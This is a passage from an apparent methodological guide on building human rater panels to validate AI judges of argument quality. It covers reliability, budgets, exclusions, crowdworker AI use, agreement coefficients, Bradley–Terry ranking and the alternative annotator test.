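Past studies have used between one and 17 raters per pair. Webis-ArgQuality-20, the 2020 collection that Ocampo and colleagues used, had one rater per pair and relied for quality control on workers having an approval rate of at least 95%. A 2019 dataset by Toledo and colleagues had 15 to 17. The table shows how panels of these sizes perform at two levels of single-rater reliability. The lower level, 0.118, is the chance-corrected agreement in the plastics study, which closely approximates R₁ when raters choose between two options.

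| Raters per item | Example | Reliability if R₁ = 0.2 | Reliability if R₁ = 0.118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Webis-ArgQuality-20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Students in the study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Habernal and Gurevych; Gienapp and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 16 | Toledo and colleagues (15 to 17) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 58 | Bamberger and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Reaching 0.80 on arguments as closely matched as those about plastics would therefore take about 30 raters, so 16 would be too few. Researchers can run a small pilot to estimate R₁ before choosing the number of raters.

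The formula assumes that raters judge independently and come from the same population. It can't correct an error they share, such as a misreading of the question. It applies to averages and vote shares, but a majority verdict can still be unstable. If 60% of the public prefer one argument, even a panel of 15 will vote for the other about 21% of the time. A panel of 16 would split eight to eight about 14% of the time, so an odd number is better if the study needs a winner for every pair.

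### When more arguments are worth more than more raters

With a fixed budget, using more raters per pair means rating fewer pairs. The choice between more raters and more pairs depends on whether researchers care about the average result or individual pairs.

Suppose they only want the average rate at which raters side with the AI judge. Its sampling variance is

V₁/n + V₂/(nk)

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of raters per pair, V₁ is how much the rate varies between pairs, and V₂ is how much individual raters vary within a pair. If the budget fixes nk at 800, the second term stays the same however the researchers divide the judgements, while the first shrinks as n grows. Say the average rate is 56% and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a different person makes each judgement, 50 pairs with 16 raters each give a standard error of 2.7 points,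 and 800 pairs with one rater each give 1.8.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were consistently more stable when n documents had one rating each than when half as many had two each.

By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports, based on simulations from seven datasets, that a fixed budget can give more reproducible comparisons between AI models when researchers collect as many as 100 responses on each of a few items.

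The results from Pandita and colleagues suggest why the advice differs. For the comments rated in batches, the cheapest adequate design had one rater per comment when the measure used only the most common label, and between four and 40 when it compared the whole spread of answers. But the conversations rated for safety needed about 40 raters each even for some measures based on the most common label.

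A developer choosing between two AI judges by their average agreement with people should usually collect judgements on more pairs of arguments. A campaign that wants to forecast how voters will divide over each argument needs more raters per pair. With only one rater per pair, neither can tell whether the arguments were closely matched or the rater was careless. A sensible compromise is to collect one or a few judgements on most pairs and 15 or more on a random subset to measure how much people disagree with one another.

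### A worked budget

The plan with 50 pairs and 16 raters per pair requires 800 judgements, or 80 people judging ten pairs each. Participants in the plastics study took 13.5 minutes on average for ten pairs and two attention checks. At that speed, 80 people would work for 18 hours in total, which would cost £216 at £12 an hour, before platform fees.

Some submissions will be unusable. Bamberger and colleagues recruited 310 people and kept 288. At the same rate of loss, researchers would need to recruit about 86 people to keep 80, which raises the cost to about £232 if everyone is paid. Two extra minutes of questions about prior opinions would add roughly £34. Using 30 raters per pair instead of 16 would take 150 people and cost £405, assuming no losses or extra questions.

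These sums are small compared with the cost of a researcher's time, so money is rarely a good reason to use only three raters per pair when the arguments are short.

### Pay, attention checks and time limits

Most platforms pay a fixed amount per task, so workers who rush earn more per hour. Bamberger and colleagues paid $4, about $17.80 an hour at the average speed, plus $1 for passing both attention checks. Fair pay doesn't guarantee honest answers, though. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $15 an hour on two platforms and still suspected most participants on one platform of using AI.

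The plastics study used two attention checks, each pairing a highly ranked argument with a deliberately damaged version, and 94.2% of participants passed both. These checks test whether people read the arguments, which an instruction such as "select the third option" doesn't. But someone choosing at random would pass both a quarter of the time, so if all 18 people who failed were choosing at random, about six others doing the same probably passed. A third check would halve the share of random choosers who pass.

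If a quality check asks raters to compare an argument with a damaged version, the damaged version has to be obviously worse. Otherwise, the check tests raters' taste. If researchers use an AI judge to choose the "right" answer to a subtler check, they may remove the raters who disagree with the AI judge and then report that the rest agree with it.

Minimum completion times catch some careless raters. Gienapp and colleagues rejected questionnaires completed in under ten minutes, or 20 seconds for each of the 30 texts, and reassigned the work. Such minimums are less useful for detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users had a longer median time than other participants (about ten minutes against six).

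### How exclusions can bias a panel

Removing raters because they disagree with the others raises agreement even if the ratings are pure noise. If five people choose between two arguments by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so a researcher who keeps the three best-matching raters for each pair of arguments will always find perfect agreement.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues did something similar, though with ratings on a three-point scale. For the 163 arguments that had more than three student ratings, they kept the three that agreed best. The agreement among their students therefore looks better than it would in a new group.

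Like Habernal and Gurevych, Gienapp and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how reliable each worker was. After they removed the judgements of roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, average agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Some of these workers were probably careless, but others may have had unusual preferences, so the increase doesn't show how much of the disagreement was error.

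On 30 pairs that the crowd had struggled to decide, three experts from the research team hardly agreed with one another either (0.03, compared with −0.07 for the crowd on all such pairs). This suggests that much of the crowd's disagreement was not the workers' fault, and that replacing them would not have produced a clear answer.

Excluding raters can change the balance of a panel even when the exclusion rules ignore the ratings. Suppose a panel has 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a plastics ban, and the opponents find ten arguments for the ban tedious. If 10% of supporters and 30% of opponents fail the attention checks, 45 supporters and 35 opponents remain, so supporters make up 56% of the panel. Researchers should set their exclusion rules in advance, check whether the rules remove more people from one side, and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

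### Raters who answer with AI help

If raters ask a chatbot which argument is better, the human benchmark will partly reflect the chatbot's judgments. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026.

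About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over time. Of the affected submissions, 64% came from 21 workers. At a 1% rate, a panel of 80 would include about one person who had help from ChatGPT.

The true rate could be higher, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But it could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than other Prolific workers do.

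Multiple-choice questions offer little protection against AI use. Among the affected submissions, 53% involved AI help with choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% involved help with attitudes, preferences or other personal responses. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers. Workers also faced little risk of rejection, since researchers approved 99.6% of affected submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions prohibited AI.

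AI use among participants can be far more common on some platforms than on others. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The survey included written answers, which are easy to paste from a chatbot, and the Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, but the gap between the platforms is much too large to be chance.

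The countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases among 50, but the original version had only four, so the difference could be luck. Doubling the survey's length didn't increase suspected use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use, but it was still an estimated 27.5% or more, and 29.4% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

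Fully automated survey-takers seem to be rare so far. Xu and Malkin saw none, though they ran their survey before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available. When they tested such agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that AI agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

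Contamination is especially harmful in tests of an AI judge because it can make the judge look more human. Suppose the judge agrees with 56% of genuine human choices, and every contaminated rater submits the answer the judge would give. With 1% contamination, measured agreement rises only to 56.4%. With 8% it reaches 59.5%, and with 83.7% it reaches 93%. The inflation would be smaller if raters used a model whose preferences differed from the judge's.

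Adding raters doesn't solve this, because answers copied from one model share the same errors, which don't cancel out. Researchers can do more by choosing the platform carefully, recording pasting and keystrokes with participants' consent, and asking about AI use with a promise that the answer won't affect pay. Requiring a short written reason, as Habernal and Gurevych did, gives researchers text to check, but it also gives raters another reason to use a chatbot.

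## Measuring agreement and combining ratings

After collecting the ratings, researchers measure how much the raters agreed and combine their answers into a human reference. They can choose among several formulas for each step, and the choice can change how good an AI judge looks.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percentage agreement* is the number of items on which two raters gave the same answer, divided by the number they both rated. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two people who chose between arguments by tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs.

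*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator of kappa is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything lower.

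For a choice between A and B, pₑ is the product of the two raters' shares of A plus the product of their shares of B. If two raters each pick A in half of 100 pairs of arguments, by chance they would both pick A in 25% of pairs and both pick B in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50. If they agree on 56 pairs, kappa is (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.12.

A hundred pairs are too few to estimate the two raters' agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.31, so they may agree no more often than they would by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends always reporting such intervals.

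### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who judged the same items, but most panels are larger. *Fleiss' kappa* handles larger panels by measuring the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then averaging across items. If seven raters split four to three on an item, for example, 9 of the 21 pairs agree, so that item adds 43% to the average. But every item needs the same number of ratings, and dropouts or rejected submissions often make that impossible.

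*Krippendorff's alpha*, the work of the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows any number of raters and any pattern of missing answers. It compares disagreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two answers to the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of rater or item. An item with only one answer is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with.

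The two raters in the example disagreed on 44 of 100 pairs, so Dₒ is 0.44. Together they gave 200 answers, half of them A. Each answer differs from 100 of the other 199, so Dₑ is 0.503 and alpha is 0.12, the same as kappa.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. When raters choose between A and B, every mismatch counts as 1. On a rating scale, researchers often square the difference, so ratings of 1 and 3 count as four times the disagreement of ratings of 1 and 2.

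### Why the coefficients can differ on the same data

| Two raters, 100 items | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks A 50 times | 56% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One picks A 70 times, the other 30 times | 56% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Each picks A 90 times | 82% | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| Three-point scale, every disagreement is one step | 56% | 0.30 | 0.56 (squared differences) |

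In the second row, the raters have opposite habits. If A is always the argument on the left, for example, one of them may favour the left and the other the right. Chance agreement for kappa falls to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, so the same 56% agreement gives a higher kappa. Alpha doesn't change, because half of the pooled answers are still A. Kappa has doubled because the raters have opposite habits, which is no reason to trust them more. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing answers, but the two match closely only when both raters use each answer about equally often.

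The third row shows the effect of a lopsided split. Two raters who each pick A 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items by chance, so observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI. Two people checked samples of an automated system's output and judged the vast majority correct. They usually agreed, yet kappa fell to 0.000 on some sets where one of them gave the same answer every time. Kappa had to be 0 on those sets because, when one rater always answers "correct", observed and expected agreement both equal the share of items that the other rater calls correct.

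The study therefore also reported percentage agreement and *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all answers that are A. In the third row, this gives 0.18, so AC1 is 0.78, while kappa is 0.00. Which figure is fairer depends on why the answers are lopsided. If most of the output was correct and both people checked it carefully, kappa is too low. If both clicked "correct" out of habit, AC1 is much too high. No coefficient can distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to report the raw percentage as well, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for its comparisons between AI judges.

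Researchers who use pairwise comparisons can mostly avoid the problem, because the choice of which argument to call A is arbitrary. If they swap the labels on a random half of the pairs, chance agreement returns to 50%, and raters who agree on 82% of pairs get a kappa of 0.64. This is only fair if each rater saw the arguments in a separate random order. If A always came first, the raters may have agreed because both liked whatever they read first, and the kappa of 0 would describe their agreement better.

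In the fourth row, each rater gives 25 low, 50 medium and 25 high scores, and no item gets a low score from one rater and a high score from the other. Ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Alpha with squared differences counts it as a smaller one, and is almost twice as high here. Comparing one study's kappa with another's alpha can therefore be quite misleading, and so can comparing an agreement figure for an AI judge with one for people if the two come from different formulas.

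There is no generally accepted minimum for agreement between raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual minimum for kappa, while social scientists often want an alpha of 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Panels that judge arguments rarely reach any of these thresholds, but the thresholds make most sense when a single person's label is used as the answer. When researchers average many raters, the reliability of the average matters more, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows that it can be high even if alpha is low.

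### Means, majorities and weighted votes

The simplest human reference for scores on a scale is the *mean*. It reflects how strongly people feel, but a harsh rater lowers the mean for every argument they judge. Researchers can correct for harshness by first subtracting each rater's own average, but this also penalises the scores from raters who were assigned unusually good arguments, because their high scores look like leniency.

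When raters choose between two arguments, most studies combine their choices by *majority vote*. A nine-to-seven vote then counts the same as a sixteen-to-nothing vote, so an AI judge that picks the losing argument is penalized equally in both cases, even though seven raters agreed with it in the first and none did in the second. Reporting the vote share avoids this problem.

A third method, *reliability weighting*, gives some raters more say than others. A simple version works as follows:

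1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability r from how often he or she matches the provisional answers.
3. Count the votes again, giving each rater a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

A rater who matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who matches 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five raters like the second. This helps against workers who click at random, because their weight falls towards zero.

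Habernal and Gurevych used a method of this kind for their 2016 dataset, and later researchers used the result. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, list the steps that reduced 16,927 pairs to a clean set of 11,642. These steps removed the 5% of pairs with the least certain labels, then 3,289 ties, then about 1,150 pairs whose labels conflicted with others. They describe the remaining pairs as noise-free. Those pairs are also the easiest 69% of the data, so an AI judge will probably score better on them than on unfiltered arguments.

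One of their examples shows how combining ratings can discard a reasonable judgment. Two arguments were for crediting Stamford Raffles, not William Farquhar, with founding Singapore. The first described Raffles's town plan. The second, written in capital letters, was that Farquhar had a boss and had to follow him. Two workers preferred the first argument and one preferred the second. That third worker may have been careless, or may have thought that taking orders was the more relevant point.

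Simpson and Gurevych also showed that cleaning the votes isn't always necessary. They trained a model directly on the workers' votes, using a method that accounts for errors in them. It predicted convincingness better than earlier methods, especially when the votes were few and unreliable.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To rank many arguments or debaters from pairwise votes, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument a strength s, such that the probability of argument i beating argument j is

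P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose raters compare arguments for a plastics ban. An argument about sea life beats one about existing bans by 36 votes to 24, and the argument about existing bans beats one about litter by 40 to 20. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 fit these votes exactly, since 3/(3+2) = 36/60 and 2/(2+1) = 40/60. The model then predicts that the sea life argument would beat the litter argument 3/4 of the time, or by 45 votes to 15, even though nobody compared the two.

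Suppose 60 people now make that comparison, and sea life wins by only 36 to 24. No set of strengths fits all three results, so the software finds the strengths that make all the votes together most likely, which are about 1.9 for sea life, 1.6 for existing bans and 1 for litter.

| Comparison | Votes for the first argument | Share | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea life against existing bans | 36 of 60 | 60% | 55% |
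| Existing bans against litter | 40 of 60 | 67% | 61% |
| Sea life against litter | 36 of 60 | 60% | 65% |

The order stays the same, but every fitted share differs from the observed one by about five points. Part of that difference may be chance variation that the model smooths out, and part may be a real pattern that the model can't fit because it gives each argument only one number.

This assumption can fail badly. If sea life beats existing bans by 60% to 40%, existing bans beats litter by the same margin, and litter beats sea life by the same margin, the model gives all three arguments equal strength. It then predicts an even split in every pair, although voters had a clear favourite in each. Fitted shares should therefore be compared with the real ones before relying on a ranking.

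Researchers who allow ties also have to decide how to count them. Robinson and colleagues gave each side half a win, so 30 votes for A, 10 for B and 60 ties would give A 60% of the wins. Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as two comparisons, one won by each side, which gives a tie twice the weight of a definite choice. With the same votes, A would have 90 wins out of 160, or 56%. The second method pulls strengths closer together, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

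### The PERSUASIO study

The August 2026 study by Robinson and colleagues is a good test of how much information the Bradley–Terry model can extract from raters who seldom agree. They built PERSUASIO, a platform for written debates, and had 22 debaters argue about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Thirteen were computer science undergraduates. The other nine were AI systems that used GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups: alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also look up political arguments in a database. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between two AI systems, 36 between a student and an AI system, and 12 between two students.

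The 22 debaters form 231 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers picked six pairs of excerpts, for a total of 1,386 pairs. Each excerpt contained four turns of debate. Seven people judged each pair of excerpts, with 3,234 raters making three comparisons each. In each comparison, a rater read excerpts from two different debates and said which of two speakers had argued more persuasively, or that they were equal.

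Alpha was only 0.188, but the ranking is based on 882 judgements of each debater. If those judgements were independent, chance would typically shift a debater's overall win rate by less than two percentage points.

Robinson and colleagues then fitted a separate ranking for each group of raters and compared it with the overall ranking. They measured the distance between two rankings as the share of the 231 pairings that appear in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 115 pairings, or half.

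| Ranking | Raters | Pairings in a different order from the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 1,591 | 7 |
| Centrist raters | 1,194 | 8 |
| Right-leaning raters | 447 | 25 |
| Raters over 70 | 58 | 51 |
| Formal debate results | none | 88 |

They conclude that the ranking is remarkably stable across groups. However, they compare each group's ranking with an overall ranking that includes the group's own votes, which makes agreement more likely. Left-leaning raters cast 49% of the votes, so even if their preferences were unrelated to everyone else's, their ranking would match the overall one on roughly three quarters of pairings.

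The same figures allow a fairer test, which is to compare the left-leaning and right-leaning rankings with each other. No rater belongs to both groups, so shared votes can't explain any agreement between them. If the left-leaning ranking differs from the overall one on 7 pairings and the right-leaning ranking differs from it on 25, the two can differ from each other on at most 32, or 14%.

Much of the stability still comes from the large gap between the AI systems and the students. The overall ranking puts all nine AI systems above all 13 students, and 117 of the 231 pairings compare an AI system with a student. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters both ranked every AI system above every student, they could disagree only on the other 114 pairings, and on up to 28% of those. There is good evidence that the AI systems came across as more persuasive than these students. It is less certain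 which AI system or which student was best, although some of the disagreement is probably just noise from the smaller right-leaning group.

The design also removed the kind of disagreement that politics is most likely to cause, because both speakers in a comparison argued for the same political side. A left-leaning rater never had to choose between a left-wing speaker and a right-wing one. The study therefore shows that people with different politics largely agree on who argues a given side well, but they might have disagreed sharply about which side had the better arguments. All the raters also lived in the UK and had been in higher education, which may have made their tastes more alike.

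### What the formal ranking measured

The nine AI systems did not lead the ranking based on formal debate results. GPT-4o with the database came first for persuasiveness but thirteenth in the formal ranking. The student who came first in the formal ranking was fifteenth for persuasiveness. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign of a gap between rhetorical polish and sound argument.

The formal results may not measure soundness well, however. A debater lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and a debate that ran out of time or turns was a draw. The AI debaters judged for themselves whether they had lost, so one could avoid losing by refusing to concede. The researchers suggest trying a neutral adjudicator.

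Luck could also have affected the order. Each student took part in only about five debates. If each of the 13 students had an even chance of winning each of five debates, with no draws, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them won four or more. Mistral Medium working alone came second without facing a student.

The researchers note that 192 debates exceed the roughly 68 comparisons that a theoretical result requires for 22 debaters. But that result describes how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of debaters, and it doesn't guarantee that 68 or even 192 will rank any particular group correctly. Without confidence intervals, the formal ranking can support the claim that persuasiveness and formal success diverged in these debates, but it provides little evidence about who reasons best.

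### Disagreement as noise or as information

Robinson and colleagues attribute their low alpha to the subjective nature of persuasion rather than to careless rating. Their stable rankings fit careless rating at least as well. If raters disagreed because political groups have different standards, the groups should have ranked the debaters differently. Individual tastes unrelated to politics could still explain the disagreement, but three comparisons per person are too few to distinguish taste from guesswork.

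Researchers are divided over how to treat such disagreement. The older view holds that each item has a best label and that dissenting votes are mostly mistakes, which averaging removes. The newer view, often called *perspectivism*, holds that several judgements of an argument can be valid at once, so researchers should keep each person's answers. Romberg and colleagues make this case for argument quality and warn that a majority vote can exclude small groups entirely.

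Careless raters can't account for all disagreement. The three experts in the comparison by Romberg and colleagues had helped to develop the definitions they were applying, so unfamiliarity with the standard can't explain why their agreement on overall quality reached only 0.44. Some of their differences may still have been errors, and the researchers say they did not try to separate errors from differences of opinion.

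*ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in online arguments, tried to identify how its raters differed. Seven people decided whether each comment told a story. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for all seven, but 0.50 and 0.61 within two smaller groups. The researchers also ranked the seven by how readily they called something a story, and concluded that the raters had stable differences in perspective. A lasting difference in strictness is more convincing evidence of this than higher agreement within groups, which is weak evidence by itself because grouping any panel by who agrees with whom will produce it.

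The most direct way to separate lasting personal differences from inconsistent answers is to ask the same people again. Suppose raters make the same choice 90% of the time when they repeat a set of comparisons a week later, but any two raters agree only 56% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.80 and 0.12. About 12% of the variation in choices then comes from preferences that everyone shares, 68% from lasting personal differences, and 20% from people changing their answers. If raters repeated only 60% of their choices, the shares would be 12%, 8% and 80%, and averaging would lose very little information about personal differences. Raters who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, so the repeated items should be hard to recognise.

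Keeping individual answers doesn't guarantee that minority views will be well represented. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used a large collection of datasets to test software designed to predict each rater's answers, and found that it did better for raters who tended to agree with others. Those who disagree may simply be more erratic, which would support the older view that disagreement is error. Or the software may rely on majority opinion and so make poor predictions for the people it was meant to include.

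### When a single label misleads

Readers can reasonably interpret some arguments differently. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, studied which human values people see behind an argument. One argument for a multi-party political system was that it would bring new ideas forward. A reader they call Alice might connect this with universalism, because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. Another, Bob, might connect it with achievement and personal security, because more parties could solve problems better. If a third reader agreed with Alice, the official label by majority vote would be universalism, and an AI judge that answered like Bob would be marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation.

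Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to flag such arguments in advance, using labels for eight values from four crowdworkers who had judged many of the same arguments. Predicting each person's labels and then comparing them worked poorly, with an average F1 of at most 0.36. A model trained directly to predict disagreement reached 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

That success may be somewhat exaggerated. To balance the training data, the researchers added machine-written paraphrases of the rarer kind of example, and the model did best on the values where people disagreed least often. If the test data also included paraphrases, the model may partly have learned to recognise them. The researchers also warn that some disagreements are noise. Even so, a rough prediction of disagreement could help researchers decide which arguments need more raters.

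A single label can hide a divided audience, and the vote counts may not reveal the division either. For example, ten raters might judge 50 pairs of arguments, each with one argument built on statistics and one built on a personal story, and split six to four in favor of the statistics every time. The counts would be the same whether the four dissenters changed from pair to pair or the same four people always chose the story.

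The majority label is "statistics" for every pair on both panels. Percentage agreement is 47% on both, and alpha is also the same because it ignores who gave which answer. Reliability weighting makes the problem worse on the second panel. The four people who prefer stories never match the provisional answer, so the method rates them as unreliable and puts the probability that statistics are better close to 1. An AI judge that always picks statistics would get a perfect score, while four readers in ten would disagree with it every time. A campaign that followed its advice would fail to persuade those readers, though it could have persuaded them with stories.

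Researchers can discover this only if they keep each rater's answers and have each person judge enough pairs for a pattern to show. If they want raters to act as examiners, it may be better to have them discuss disputed cases and settle on an answer, as the two people in *Move Fast and Mend Things* did. Discussion suits a written standard that someone may have misapplied, but not a question about what persuades people, because a reader who gives way may still have found the other argument more convincing.

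## Testing an AI judge against the human panel

Once researchers have the panel's answers, they can ask the AI judge the same questions and count how often it agrees with the panel. They can easily inflate that count by accident, for instance by rewording the prompt until the score improves, so they should decide most of the test's design before they see any results.

### Setting up the test

A sensible procedure has six steps:

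1. Fix the question, the permitted answers and the prompt, keeping them as close as possible to what the raters saw.
2. Adjust the prompt on one set of arguments, then run the test on a separate, *held-out* set.
3. Show the AI judge every pair in both orders, or randomise the order.
4. Run the judge several times on each pair.
5. Choose the comparison with the panel, and the result that would count as a pass, before looking at the answers.
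6. Report how much the result might change with different arguments and with different raters.

Trying several prompts on the test arguments gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 AI models as judges on 20 datasets, with up to five ways of prompting each. The judges passed the researchers' test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 when a pass with any prompt counted. Some prompts probably suit some tasks better, but only testing on new data could show how much of the increase was luck.

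Any worked examples in the prompt also have to come from outside the test set. A model may have seen the human labels in published datasets during training, so new arguments are safer. If the judge will later score arguments on new topics, researchers should hold out whole topics too, since testing it on 50 pairs about plastics can't show how well it judges arguments about immigration.

Repeated runs matter because models often give different answers to the same prompt. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each AI judge rated each text ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. The test should also match how researchers will use the judge. If they plan to ask it once per pair, averaging ten runs during the test will make it look steadier than it will be in practice.

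An AI judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small models score 300 AI-written answers from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score in all three runs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the people's average score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, and Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

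To estimate uncertainty, Tiwari resampled the answers and obtained a 95% range of 0.145 to 0.405 for Llama's correlation. Resampling the raters as well would have changed little, because any two of them correlated at 0.967 on average. Raters of arguments disagree far more, so it makes sense to resample both the raters and the argument pairs, as in the two-way bootstrap described earlier. When comparing the AI judge with a typical rater, researchers should calculate the difference between their scores in each resample. Both judged the same pairs, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and taking the difference would partly cancel this out.

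### Three ways to compare the judge with the panel

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the panel mean | Does the AI judge order the arguments as the panel does? | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Agreement with the majority | How often does it choose the argument most raters preferred? | How close the vote was |
| Replacement of one rater | Does it match the other raters as well as a removed rater did? | A minority that consistently disagrees |

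A campaign choosing the best few arguments from a thousand mainly needs to rank them well, so correlation is a suitable measure. Agreement with the majority suits a judge that only has to pick winners. Replacement is the natural comparison for researchers who want to save money by hiring fewer raters.

An AI judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores but agree with them poorly. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the example of a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.45. They tested 54 AI judges on whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three experts, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts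 agreed with one another, or better.

In the plastics study by Bamberger and colleagues, the AI judge's 50 verdicts correlated with the raters' vote shares at 0.49, matched the majority on 72% of pairs and scored 0.841 on a measure of replacement. A researcher who chose among these figures after seeing the results could call the same judge mediocre or excellent.

### The highest correlation a perfect judge could reach

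Imagine a judge that knew exactly how strongly the whole population preferred each argument. It still wouldn't correlate perfectly with a panel, because the panel's average also contains chance variation from the particular people who took part. The highest correlation it could expect is

r_max = √R

where R is the panel's reliability. R is the share of the variation in the panel's averages that comes from the population's real preferences, so it is also the share that a perfect judge could explain. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is why the ceiling is the square root.

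A panel with a reliability of 0.80 therefore has a ceiling of 0.89. The plastics panel, with about 58 raters per pair, had a reliability of about 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.94. With seven raters per pair, its reliability would have been about 0.48 and its ceiling 0.70. A researcher might then dismiss a judge with a correlation of 0.60, even though it had reached 86% of the maximum.

The ceiling is lower still for a judge that only names a winner, because its picks don't distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one. If the population's preferences follow a bell curve centred on an even split, perfect picks correlate with them at about 0.80. Multiplying by 0.94 gives a ceiling of about 0.75 for the plastics study. The AI judge's correlation of 0.49 was about two thirds of that. Asking the judge to forecast the share of readers who would prefer each argument would have removed this extra limit.

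Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain every low correlation. The nine raters in Tiwari's study had a reliability of 0.996, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of 0.998, and the two models' low scores came from their own ratings.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a procedure for deciding whether an AI judge could replace a rater. It is a leave-one-out comparison, and it needs at least three raters and, as a rule, 50 to 100 items:

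1. Remove one rater from the panel.
2. For each item that rater judged, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the removed rater, and the share who gave the same answer as the AI judge.
3. Count how often the AI judge's share was at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's was at least as high as the AI judge's. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract a *cost allowance*, ε, from the rater's figure, because the AI judge is cheaper. Test whether the AI judge's figure is significantly higher than the result.
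5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of significance tests.
6. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of raters whom the AI judge beat. It passes if this is at least half.

The *advantage probability* is the AI judge's figure from step 3, averaged over all the raters. It has no cost allowance or significance test, and Calderon and colleagues recommend it for comparing one AI judge with another. The winning rate is too coarse for that, because with three raters it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For ratings on a scale, the procedure compares distances from the other raters' scores.

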